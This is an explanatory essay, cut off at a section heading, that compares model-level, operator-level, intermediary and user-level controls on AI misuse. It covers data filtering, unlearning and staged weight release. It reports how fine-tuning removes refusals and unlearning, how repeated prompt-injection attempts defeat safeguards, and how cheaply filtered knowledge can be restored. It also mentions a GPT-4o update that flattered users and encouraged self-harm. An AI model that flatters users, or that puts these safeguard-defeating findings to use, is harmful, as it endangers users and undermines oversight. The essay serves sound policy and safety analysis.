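# Where to place controls on AI misuse: the model, the service, the platform or the user

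## What a control point is and how to compare them

People misuse artificial intelligence when they use it to defraud others, write malicious software, produce sexual images of children or look for help with building weapons. Developers, businesses and governments can try to limit such uses at several places between the training of a model and a person reading its answer. Each of these places is a control point. The main ones are the model, the company that runs it, the intermediaries that bring it to the public (model hubs, cloud hosts, app stores, payment companies) and the individual user. The choice among them determines who has to prevent misuse and who bears the consequences when a limit stops an innocent person or fails to stop a guilty one.

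### One request and four places to stop it

Suppose someone asks a chatbot to write a message that impersonates a bank. The chatbot's answer depends partly on choices its developer made long before the request, starting with the data. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that more than 100 experts helped to guide, describes the usual order of work. A developer collects and cleans an enormous body of text, and may leave out dangerous subjects at this stage (data filtering). It then trains a model on what remains, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal units act on one another. The weights hold everything the model has learned. The developer then prepares the raw model for use through fine-tuning, which is further training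 on a smaller set of data, and can reward it for declining requests like the one about the bank. All of these steps happen at the model-level control point, where the developer acts in advance and for every user at once, without knowing who will ask or why.

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The company that operates a system can run a classifier (a separate model that labels text as allowed or forbidden) on each request before it reaches the main model and on each answer before it reaches the user. It can also look for suspicious patterns in an account's history and close the account. The developer and the operator are often the same company, but a shop's customer-service bot may run on another company's model, in which case either company could block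 a forbidden message.

The operator may also rely on an app store to distribute its app, a card company to process payments and a cloud host to supply computers. Any of these businesses can withdraw its service from an operator that tolerates fraud, though none of them normally reads the request. Someone can also check the user, for instance by asking for proof of age at sign-up or for a verified identity before certain features open. Whether the operator, the app store or a specialist firm carries out this check, it counts as a user-level control because the decision depends on who is asking.

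### Why nobody can recall a published model

This route assumes a hosted model, which stays on its provider's computers and is available through an app or a programming interface. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run or alter the model on their own machines. Many people call such models "open source", usually wrongly, since most developers release the weights but not the training data or training code. Some companies offer a middle option, letting customers fine-tune a hosted model without giving them the weights.

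When a model's weights are published, users can run a downloaded copy on a computer they own or rent, so their requests don't pass through a company that operates the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) describe the consequences in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The developer may supply a filter with the weights, but the user can switch it off. The developer also cannot watch for abuse, check its customers or enforce its terms of use. Only the limits built into the weights stay with the model, and fine-tuning can undo those too. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will defeat any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make defeating them burdensome.

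In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe the same change as a transfer of control from the developer to everyone downstream. One of the two organisations behind the document, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open models itself, which gives the description some weight as an admission. Tse, Galeev and colleagues add, however, that the largest open-weight models need substantial computing power and skill to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk among well-resourced actors. An actor who has to rent that computing power again goes through an intermediary, the cloud host.

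Two OpenAI releases in 2025 show that a company can withdraw a model it hosts but cannot recall one whose weights it has published. In April the company updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users to excess and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. In August it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b. By the time Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading that model from the hub Hugging Face more than three million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall those copies. A hub can delete its own copy. According to Bengio and colleagues, this is a significant barrier to many casual wrongdoers, but a motivated person can still find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Similarly, a corrected version helps only where downstream developers choose to install it. Timing matters too, because a company that hosts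 a model can still publish its weights later, whereas publication is irreversible. Theft could also put a hosted model's weights beyond recall, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025.

### Four tests

Leakage is misuse that continues by a route the control does not cover, either because the model is outside its developer's control or because a substitute exists. Circumvention means getting past a control on a route that it does cover. For example, if a law makes some websites check ages, leakage occurs when a 15-year-old moves to a site that has no check. Circumvention occurs when the same teenager enters a site that does check by using a VPN, a service that makes a visitor appear to be in another place.

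Leakage and circumvention call for different remedies. Improving an age check doesn't stop people from moving to a site without one, and extending the law to more sites doesn't stop them from using a VPN. The same act can also be leakage for one control and circumvention for another. If a fraudster gives up on a hosted chatbot, downloads an open-weight model and fine-tunes away its refusals, this is leakage for the chatbot's classifier, because the fraudster has left the route it covers, but circumvention for the refusals in the downloaded model.

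A control's privacy burden depends on what people must reveal, to whom, and how long the information is kept. Most of this burden falls on law-abiding people because they are the majority of users. A refusal built into a model's weights requires no information about the user, while an identity check requires a good deal. Every control also over-blocks to some extent, meaning that it refuses legitimate requests or users. People often confuse over-blocking with strictness, but a filter can refuse a nurse who asks about overdoses and still let a persistent wrongdoer through.

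Enforceability is an authority's ability to make the responsible party act. The authority has to know who that party is, have legal power over it, and be able to tell whether it complied. A rule is easy to enforce against a handful of large companies with offices and bank accounts, but not against an anonymous person who reposts a model's weights from another country.

### When a third party should answer for someone else's wrong

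Most of these controls ask one party to prevent the misconduct of another. Lawyers had a theory of this well before there were chatbots. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, examined liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation from the wrongdoer. The typical gatekeeper of the time was an accountant or lawyer whose signature a dishonest client needed. As Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, recounts, Kraakman set four conditions for compelling such a person to keep the gate:

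1. The misconduct is serious, and practicable penalties on the wrongdoer do not deter it.
2. Gatekeepers lack sufficient private reasons to prevent it of their own accord.
3. They can and will prevent it reliably, "regardless of the preferences and market alternatives of wrongdoers".
4. Legal rules can induce them to detect it at reasonable cost.

Kraakman also counted the harm to innocent third parties, since a gatekeeper that could be held liable becomes more suspicious of all its clients. It may raise its prices or ask for more documents, and honest customers may then leave while a fraudster who expects a large gain stays.

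The first condition is often easy to meet online. MacCarthy (2010), in *Payment Intermediaries & Online Liability*, gives the usual argument for turning to intermediaries, which is that governments cannot easily find wrongdoers on the internet but the companies that serve those wrongdoers can. The second condition varies by company, and the law can discourage companies from meeting it. In 1991 an American court treated the online service CompuServe as a mere distributor of an allegedly defamatory newsletter on its system. Four years later another court held its rival Prodigy to the stricter standard of a publisher because Prodigy screened its message boards to keep them suitable for families. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason to stop screening. Congress overrode the Prodigy ruling by statute in 1996.

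The fourth condition depends largely on what the gatekeeper has to do. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn away bad customers based on some simple sign, from chaperones, who monitor and influence a client over a long relationship, and whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. An app store that removes an app after a complaint is a bouncer. A chatbot company that studies months of an account's conversations for signs of fraud is closer to a chaperone, a role that costs more and is more intrusive.

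Gatekeeping for AI is most vulnerable on the third condition. An accountant's refusal stops a fraud if the client cannot do without an audit and every other accountant would refuse as well. If one accountant in the city will sign anything, the client can go there, however strict the others are. Zittrain describes the same thing happening with file-sharing. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled against Grokster, a company whose software people used to copy music and films, but the ruling had no practical effect on the distribution or use of such software. Newer programs worked without any central service that a court could shut down. Zittrain expected regulators to turn next to software makers and demand programs that the makers could recall or modify after sale. Open-weight models fit that history fairly well, except that their makers cannot recall them. They also give people refused by a closed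 model a good alternative. Bengio and colleagues put the leading open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

### How much misuse a control removes

A little arithmetic puts leakage and circumvention on one scale. Let *c* be the share of all misuse that takes place on routes the control covers. Of that, a share *b* gets past the control, so the control stops *c*(1 − *b*). Of those it stops, a share *s* move elsewhere and carry on. What the control removes from the world is therefore

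*c* × (1 − *b*) × (1 − *s*).

If there are 1,000 attempts at misuse, with *c* = 0.8, *b* = 0.05 and *s* = 0.5, the control covers 800 of them. Forty of those get past it, and it stops the other 760, or 95%. But 380 of the 760 succeed somewhere else, so the control removes only 380 of the original 1,000 attempts, or 38%. Of the 620 that remain, 40 are circumvention and 580 are leakage, made up of the 200 that the control never covered and the 380 that moved.

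| Change to the starting case | *c* | *b* | *s* | Misuse removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 38% |
| Nobody gets past the control | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 40% |
| The control covers more routes | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 43% |
| Half as many people move elsewhere | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 57% |

With these numbers, a perfect filter would remove another two percentage points of misuse, while halving the movement to substitutes would remove another nineteen. In practice the quantities also affect one another. A law that reaches a rival site raises *c* and probably lowers *s*, because it leaves fewer places to go. Enforceability matters too, because a rule covers only the companies that somebody can make obey it. The formula leaves out loss of privacy and over-blocking, so a control that removes 38% of misuse may still do more harm than good.

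Averages can hide differences between casual and determined users. Suppose 900 of the same 1,000 attempts come from casual users and 100 from determined ones, and the control covers 80% of each group. It stops all 720 casual attempts it covers, but 344 of those move elsewhere, so it removes 376. Of the 80 determined attempts it covers, it stops 40, but 36 of those move elsewhere, so it removes 4. The total removed is again 380, the average share of covered attempts that get past is again 0.05, and the average share of stopped attempts that move elsewhere is again 0.5. Yet the control has removed 42% of casual misuse and only 4% of determined misuse. If a determined attempt does ten times the harm of a casual one, the control has prevented about 22% of the harm. For a danger such as a biological weapon, where a single success could outweigh all the other harm, the overall percentage of attempts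 removed is almost useless as a measure of the harm prevented.

Repeated attempts also distort *b*. If each try is independent, a filter that misses one attempt in twenty will let through about 40% of the people who try ten times. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update*, looked at developers' own tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker gives a model inputs designed to defeat its safeguards. For major models released up to July 2025, attackers who had ten tries succeeded about half the time. So *b* should count people who eventually get through. A company that instead reports the share of single attempts it blocks makes its control look more effective.

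The usual answer to weak safeguards is to stack them, which engineers call defence in depth. If two independent filters each miss 5% of attempts, together they miss 0.25%. Independence is doubtful, though, because someone skilled enough to beat one filter is more likely than average to beat the next. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed against each layer in turn defeated several at once. Stacking also affects only *b*. Adding filters to a company's own service doesn't reduce the harm done by people who have gone elsewhere, unless the substitute is so much worse that moving to it limits the harm they can do.

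## The case for putting limits into the model itself

A limit built into a model's weights stays with every copy of the model, unlike a filter on a company's own service. It works offline and needs no operator. It also collects no data about users, so a hospital that keeps patient records on its own machines can run the model without sharing its queries with anyone.

People who favour this approach generally want a model that is unable to help with misuse, rather than one that only declines to. They reason, as do Tse and colleagues, that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never learned. Ideally, removing the limit would take about as many resources as training a new model, which would be a serious obstacle. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger of the two models took 2.1 million hours of computing on H100 chips. Researchers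 call the amount of fine-tuning or other alteration that a built-in limit withstands its tamper resistance.

Developers have four main techniques, and their timing matters a great deal. Developers can filter the data before the main training run, suppress a subject during the run, or apply refusal training or unlearning afterwards.

### Limits added after training

In refusal training, the developer gives the model dangerous requests and rewards it for declining them. The model keeps whatever it learned about viruses or explosives from its training text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) attributes this weakness to how developers build models. The main training run gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later stages only make them usable. On this account, refusal training changes when a model uses an ability but not the ability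 itself.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests before OpenAI published it. Its refusal rate on those requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning on common, harmless data can also weaken refusals, so a firm that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken them without noticing.

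Unlearning is meant to go deeper, by training a finished model to do badly on a chosen subject while preserving its other abilities. One common method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), pushes the model's internal activity towards random values when it processes text on that subject. Another, circuit breaking, reroutes the activity so that it no longer resembles the original. Either can make a model appear to lack the knowledge in an ordinary test. But the knowledge tends to return quickly under further training, which suggests that these methods hide it rather than remove it. Tse and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading methods.

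The published figures for such defences also call for some caution. Casper and colleagues found that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of hostile training examples. When other researchers test the same defences, the best last for several hundred training steps, each of which adjusts the weights once using a small batch of text. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. The figures for filtering and suppression may call for the same caution, since the designers ran most of those tests too.

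### Filtering the text before training

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model trained without text about a dangerous subject would be harder to adapt for misuse. The researchers measured knowledge related to biological weapons using a harmless proxy, WMDP-Bio, which is a public set of multiple-choice questions on topics such as dual-use virology (research that serves medicine but could also help an attacker).

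Their filter had two stages. The first searched each training document for key terms that a language model had drawn from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further review. The rest could go to a classifier, a small language model that the team had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to estimate how likely a document was to contain the unwanted material. They needed the second stage because words like "pathogen" also appear in harmless pages, such as advice on washing vegetables. Because the word search passed most documents, the classifier used only about 0.83% as much computing as training the model did.

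The team then trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). One model was trained on unfiltered data. For a "strong filter" model, the team removed every document that the keyword list had flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase richer in specialised text. A "weak filter" model had the same main phase, but in the final phase the classifier could restore flagged documents, so only 4.96% were removed. Only that phase used the full two-stage procedure. In the other filtered phases, the team relied on the keyword list alone, preferring to lose harmless biology documents rather than miss harmful ones.

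A model can beat chance on the original benchmark without knowing the subject, because always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46%, while random guessing should score 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, leaving 868. They also made a second test of 1,076 questions in which the model rates each answer without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on this second test. The team saw no decline in the models' scores on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

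Researchers then trained the models on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the forbidden subject, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this substantially, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking. Training on unrelated text also quickly undid circuit breaking, but it did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. This second result matters because honest users often fine-tune models without intending to restore such knowledge.

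However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that it is given. The team wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstracts. A search tool could supply the same information. Circuit breaking helped here, and combining it with filtering protected against more than either did alone. But no combination of defences withstood both hostile training and supplied information. An attempt to teach the models false biology also failed, and often left them knowing more than filtering alone had.

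O'Brien and colleagues reply that if dangerous information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model would add little. Casper and colleagues suggest another possible reply, that a model that lacks relevant knowledge might be worse at searching for technical answers than one that has it, just as human novices are worse at this than experts. They knew of no direct test of this in large models.

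Running 10,000 steps is also cheaper than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) treat 10,000 steps as enough to restore the lost knowledge and estimate that the computing would cost under $100. Their estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable text and knows how to fine-tune a model. The text may be harder to get, since producing the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000. O'Brien and colleagues think that good material for an attack could require tens of thousands of dollars and considerable expert work, though they admit that nobody understands this relationship well. The filter's protection therefore depends much more on how scarce the missing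 text is than on the price of computing.

The protein study tests this in a field where the missing data are easier to get. Maiwald and colleagues trained models that predict protein sequences much as a chatbot predicts words, with sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, and left viral proteins out of the training data. The omission hurt predictions about viral proteins, especially in larger models, but barely changed predictions about other proteins. Training on the missing sequences almost entirely restored performance, and cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model. Developers of specialised biology models have relied on leaving out such data as a safeguard.

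A finer filter can remove more knowledge with less damage. Rathi and Radford blanked out medical words and phrases in training documents instead of discarding whole documents. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject, in models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. Their largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. When they discarded whole documents, the equivalent fraction was about one thirtieth. Both methods became more effective as the models grew, which is encouraging for developers of large models. But these comparisons only measure how much knowledge a model lacks, and a capable model may learn a missing subject quickly once someone teaches it.

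### Suppressing a subject during training

Filtering withholds text on an unwanted subject, but a model can still learn about the subject from the remaining documents, many of which mention it in passing. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) therefore also trained models against the subject. An ordinary training step adjusts a model's weights to make the actual next word in a text more probable. They added suppression steps, which make the actual next word less probable in text on the unwanted subject.

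Glarou and Jaggi also used medicine as the stand-in. They ranked the documents in a large web collection by medical content with a classifier and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of all tokens. They used the most medical quarter of the removed text for suppression, with one suppression step after every 50 ordinary training steps. The training software kept separate records of recent adjustments for the two kinds of step. With shared records, the models at first appeared to have lost far more medical knowledge, but nearly all of the extra effect vanished within the first few steps of hostile training, and the models' knowledge of biology was badly damaged.

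The measure of success was the amount of text from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, that a model needed before it could predict unseen PubMed text as well as an unfiltered model of the same size. These are the results, in millions of tokens:

| Model size (parameters) | Document filtering | Document filtering, then unlearning (RMU) | Word-level filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
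|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

In the largest model, suppression made recovery take about 20 times as much effort, with little loss of general ability. This advantage grew with each increase in model size, whereas unlearning after training added little to that effort at any size.

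Glarou and Jaggi trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, or roughly 20.6 billion tokens for 1.03 billion parameters. Even after the twentyfold increase, an attacker could undo the effect, on this measure, with 2.09 million tokens, about 0.01% of the text that went into the model. Glarou and Jaggi acknowledge that these budgets are small. When they continued the hostile training well past that point, the suppressed models still did worse on medical questions than models with document filtering, but no worse than those with word-level filtering. Some of the advantage therefore depends on how long the hostile training lasts.

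### Why filtering looks strong in one study and weak in the other

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering alone resisted up to 305 million tokens of further training, about 3,000 times the 0.10 million after which it failed in *DETER*. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were originally trained on far more text, but that explains only part of the gap. As a share of the original training text, the two figures are about 0.055% and 0.0005%, which still differ by a factor of more than 100.

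One reason for the difference is that knowledge relevant to biological weapons is fairly specialised and comes from relatively few documents, while medical knowledge is spread across the web. Even after the most medical fifth of a web collection is removed, the rest still contains plenty of biology, news about hospitals and people describing their symptoms. A model trained on what remains therefore starts much closer to the medical knowledge that the filter was meant to remove.

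The goals were also different. Glarou and Jaggi stopped counting once a model could predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model, while O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a model could pick out correct facts. Part of predicting medical papers is probably learning how they are written, which takes little text. To guard against this problem, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, included general scientific papers in the ordinary training data, so that a model's scores would reflect the subject and not the format. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* was also trained on about 80 tokens per parameter, four times as many as the one in *DETER*, so a filtered model presumably had more knowledge to match.

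Model size is a weaker explanation than it looks. *Deep Ignorance* used models nearly seven times as large, and Rathi and Radford, as well as Maiwald and colleagues, found that filtering removes more from larger models. But in the *DETER* results, the training needed to undo document filtering did not rise between 113 million and 1.03 billion parameters, although it did rise with proteins. On present evidence, neither 305 million tokens nor 0.10 million is a safe guide to what would happen with a model of several hundred billion parameters. The comparison between techniques is more dependable, because in both studies limits that shape the main training run outlast those added afterwards.

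### Facts are easier to remove than skills

A more basic objection is that much misuse needs no special knowledge. A model can write a convincing fake message from a bank because it writes well, and a developer cannot filter out that ability without also removing the ability to write genuine ones. Casper and colleagues summarise the evidence similarly, saying that filtering out whole areas of science or engineering seems to produce durable limits, but filtering out toxic language, text that complies with harmful requests, or very narrow scientific topics does not.

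O'Brien and colleagues' explanation is that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, so removing those documents removes the fact. But rudeness or willingness to help with a crime requires no precise knowledge and can arise from almost any text. Models seem to need to see examples of harmful tone to learn to reject it, but the same doesn't seem true of harmful facts, though some researchers had suggested it was true of harmful material in general. Rathi and Radford found that models with word-level filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered models did.

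Hacking is especially hard to limit within the model because finding a flaw in a program to repair it takes largely the same skills as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues list separating offensive hacking from defensive security as an open question. The stakes have risen since then. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, a statement by the American AI company Thinking Machines, cites Anthropic's report in April 2026 that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems and browsers.

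Thinking Machines replies that dangerous ability may not come automatically with general intelligence. Much of biology consists of specific findings, such as which reagent works under which conditions, that a model has to read and cannot work out for itself. The company admits that a strong enough model might rederive what a filter removed, and that dangerous knowledge may be too hard to separate from ordinary knowledge. Its argument is also much more persuasive for biology than for code. Roland and colleagues did separate out knowledge from cybersecurity papers, but they measured how well a model predicted such papers, which is weak evidence of whether it could break into a network.

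Even in biology, a partial filter may achieve nothing. OpenAI cut several biological datasets for gpt-oss by about half, but Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability without that cut. Halving a dataset doesn't remove a subject from it, since the remaining papers on a virus still describe the virus. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed everything their filter flagged.

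### The same limit for defenders and attackers

A limit in the weights applies to every user, so a model trained without any text about a virus is as useless to a vaccine researcher as to a would-be poisoner. This is bad by the usual standards of over-blocking, because the people with the most legitimate need for the knowledge lose the most.

Roland and colleagues propose adding small modules to a model, one for each sensitive subject, so that the developer can delete a module for the general public and keep it for vetted researchers. When the model trains on virology papers, the software switches on the virology module along with the shared core. It always updates the module but updates the core only some of the time, so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rarely used programming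 language, deleting a module worked about as well as never training on its subject. Deletion also withstood hostile training much better than unlearning did. The pattern held in models of up to 5 billion parameters. The method needed one training run, while separate filtered models would have needed five.

The hostile training in these tests used only about half a million tokens, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with more. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) describes a related method that also produces a full version and a stripped version from a single run. The trade-off is that, even in the configuration that served both purposes best, the full version had a 30% compute penalty on biology, the subject a vetted biologist would want it for.

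Both methods still need a check on the user, because the weights cannot identify who is asking and somebody has to decide who gets the full version. The developer also cannot publish the full version, because a leak by a single vetted recipient would defeat the restriction. O'Brien and colleagues suggest something similar for hosted models, where a company could train a filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a library of sensitive papers. This would take advantage of a weakness they had found, that filtered models can use information someone gives them.

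Specialists can still restore a subject that was filtered out of an open-weight model if they have the relevant material and skill. A virology laboratory has its own papers and data, so if restoring the subject costs under $100 in computing, the laboratory can do so for its own legitimate purposes. The low cost also weakens security, since the filter stops only people who lack the material or skill. This is a crude way to restrict access, but a defensible one when the main fear is misuse by novices. It fails once a skilled person shares an altered copy that novices can download.

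### Publishing, staging or withholding the weights

No built-in limit is known to hold against a determined and well-supplied attacker, so the decision whether to publish a model at all is itself a control, and the last one the developer has full power over. Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones to guide that decision. In the green zone, the remaining risk is acceptable even if someone strips out the safeguards and trains the model for harm, so the developer can publish. In the yellow zone, the developer should release the model in stages or to approved users. In the red zone, it should suspend release. The developer has to assess the most dangerous version that a well-resourced outsider could make from the weights, so a model that would be safe enough as a hosted service can be too dangerous to publish.

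OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss came close to this standard. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing, and trained versions of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They compared these with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The altered gpt-oss fell short of o3 overall. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and did worse on the others, while on tests by the non-profit SecureBio it did about as well as o3 on average.

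OpenAI used this evidence to assess whether an attacker could raise gpt-oss to the High level and whether publishing it would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. Its Safety Advisory Group concluded that an attacker could not. The company concluded that publication would not, because on most tests some existing open model already came close. Wallace and colleagues note that they had not given those rival models the same hostile training, so their comparison understates what the rivals could do. This makes gpt-oss look riskier relative to the rivals than it is, which is a safer error than understating its risk.

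Few other developers reported anything similar. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports for ten of the most downloaded open-weight model families of 2025. Six mentioned selecting training data for safety, sometimes in only a sentence or two. Only the gpt-oss report described tests of the model after hostile fine-tuning, and none mentioned tamper-resistant training or a staged release. The reports for DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 mentioned none of these measures. Companies may have taken measures they did not report, but outsiders cannot tell.

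Practice in 2026 was better in some cases. Before publishing its model Inkling, Thinking Machines ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and trained versions of the model to comply with harmful requests. The altered versions gave no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models did. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that when Inkling came out in July, the company held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until testing was complete. It has since published those too. However, the software developer Willison (2026) found Inkling's model card much shorter than he had come to expect from American laboratories, and its account of the training data almost empty.

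Z.AI, which had reported no safeguards of this type for GLM-4.5, released GLM-5.3 in stages in August 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for the company, Z.AI first let vetted security partners examine the model, then offered wider access through an API, and released the weights last, after the safety evaluations. This gives defenders time to prepare, although releasing the weights is still irreversible.

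OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified releasing their models by arguing that the models added little to what people could already download. This is reasonable for a single release, because withholding a model removes very little misuse when an equally good substitute exists. It is troubling as a general rule, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases could each add a little and together add a great deal, and the argument would never require a developer to withhold one. Tse and colleagues recognise this and want developers to review the cumulative trend from time to time, but a developer acting alone has little reason to be the one that stops.

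Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Outsiders cannot inspect the model, adapt it to neglected languages or run it privately, and defenders lose a tool. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered approach to release and criticises treating openness as a goal in itself. Thinking Machines similarly wants developers to choose the most open option that the evidence supports at each stage, though it has not yet settled what evidence should justify moving to the next stage. One of its intermediate stages is hosted fine-tuning. This gives users more scope for misuse than a service that only answers questions, but the company can still monitor what they do with the model and cut them off.

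## The case for controls at the company that runs the model

People who favour controls at the company that runs a hosted model argue that whether a request is harmful often depends on its context, and that the company has some of this context while the model's weights contain none. They add that the company can fix a failed safeguard for every user at once, sometimes on the same day.

### What the operator knows about a request

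Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that a model often lacks the context to determine whether a request is harmful. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends emails that trick people into opening a harmful file or web page. Such an email may only mention a close deadline and ask the recipient to click on a link. The malicious part is the linked page, which the fraudster doesn't need to show the model. A model could therefore refuse to write phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all. Similarly, a model can't determine whether an essay question is somebody's homework. Even a model that never wrote a falsehood could help with disinformation, because a propagandist could ask it for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone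 does with it, such as sexual images of children, which they think a model should refuse to produce.

An operator can review all the requests an account has made. Narayanan and Kapoor consider it far easier to judge an account than a single request, since an account may have made hundreds. One request for an urgent message from a bank's fraud department could come from the bank itself, or from a company that trains staff to recognise such messages. Four hundred of these requests from an account opened yesterday, each with a different recipient's name, are much harder to explain innocently. Analysts can also work backwards from an attack, for instance by tracing a disinformation campaign to the account that generated its text. The risk of suspension or prosecution may deter some people too.

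This advantage is limited because a hosted model also receives the current conversation, so the operator mainly adds the account's history and details. The operator usually can't see the page behind the link either. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore go further and want most defences placed where attackers use a model's output, which is often outside any AI system. Against phishing, they recommend email scanners and lists of known malicious web addresses, which work the same way whether a person or a model wrote the email.

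How far to follow them depends on whether someone downstream can stop the harm. Email providers can do this for phishing. For biological weapons, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that the information was already on the internet and that the hard parts were obtaining materials and working in a laboratory. That was a reasonable view of the models of early 2024. But Bengio and colleagues report that by late 2025 three leading developers had strengthened their safeguards because they could not rule out, from their own tests, that new models would help someone make such weapons. There is also no equivalent of a spam filter for a biological attack. O'Keefe (2024), in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. This modest conclusion better fits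 the variety of misuse.

Narayanan and Kapoor also concede that downstream defences impose a large cost on the rest of society while developers keep the profits from beneficial uses, which is a reason to make operators pay for some of the prevention. One of their own proposals would do this by requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse.

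### Lending a tool without handing it over

Shevlane's *Structured Access* (2022) gave the operator's approach its name and much of its theory. Structured access means letting people use a model through a controlled interaction, without giving them enough information to alter or rebuild it. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building. The comparison works because a model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use. Someone who holds the file has both, but a company can let people use the tool and keep the information to itself.

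Shevlane argues that selective publication can't achieve the same result, because any release with enough information for the beneficial uses also has enough for the harmful ones. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to produce text. The file was useless on its own, but users who found substitute code online had the whole chatbot.

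Structured access needs two kinds of control. Controls on use determine who may use the model and for what. Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping those limits by altering the model or building their own version. Keeping the weights on the company's servers provides most of the second kind of control, and capping the number of requests makes it harder to train a copy on the model's answers.

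Controls on use can be procedures as well as properties of the model. For example, a developer that doesn't want its model to make medical diagnoses could remove medical text from the training data. It could instead keep the text and deny access to customers who want the model for diagnosis, so that other customers could still use it to translate medical leaflets. The developer can also give vetted users more access than it gives the public.

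OpenAI placed early controls of this kind on GPT-3, a language model it released in 2020. The company treated some uses as generally safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage, and banned others, such as spam. It considered sensitive uses, such as writing social media posts, case by case. OpenAI could also check whether applications that outside developers built on the model kept to their stated purpose. If a developer promised a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions and later removed the restriction, OpenAI could see the change in the requests it received.

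Shevlane raises the objection that structured access concentrates power in AI companies, which have a commercial interest in the decisions they make. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as governments forbid shops to sell alcohol to children. Shevlane also doubts that publishing a model distributes power. Publication lets each person use the model but gives them no say over how others use it, and it may mainly benefit those who are already powerful. For example, an employee can't use an AI surveillance system on the boss. This argument weakens the case for publication more than it supports control by companies. Where no outside body sets the rules, the company still decides who gets access, and a customer it refuses may have nowhere to appeal.

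### From request to suspension

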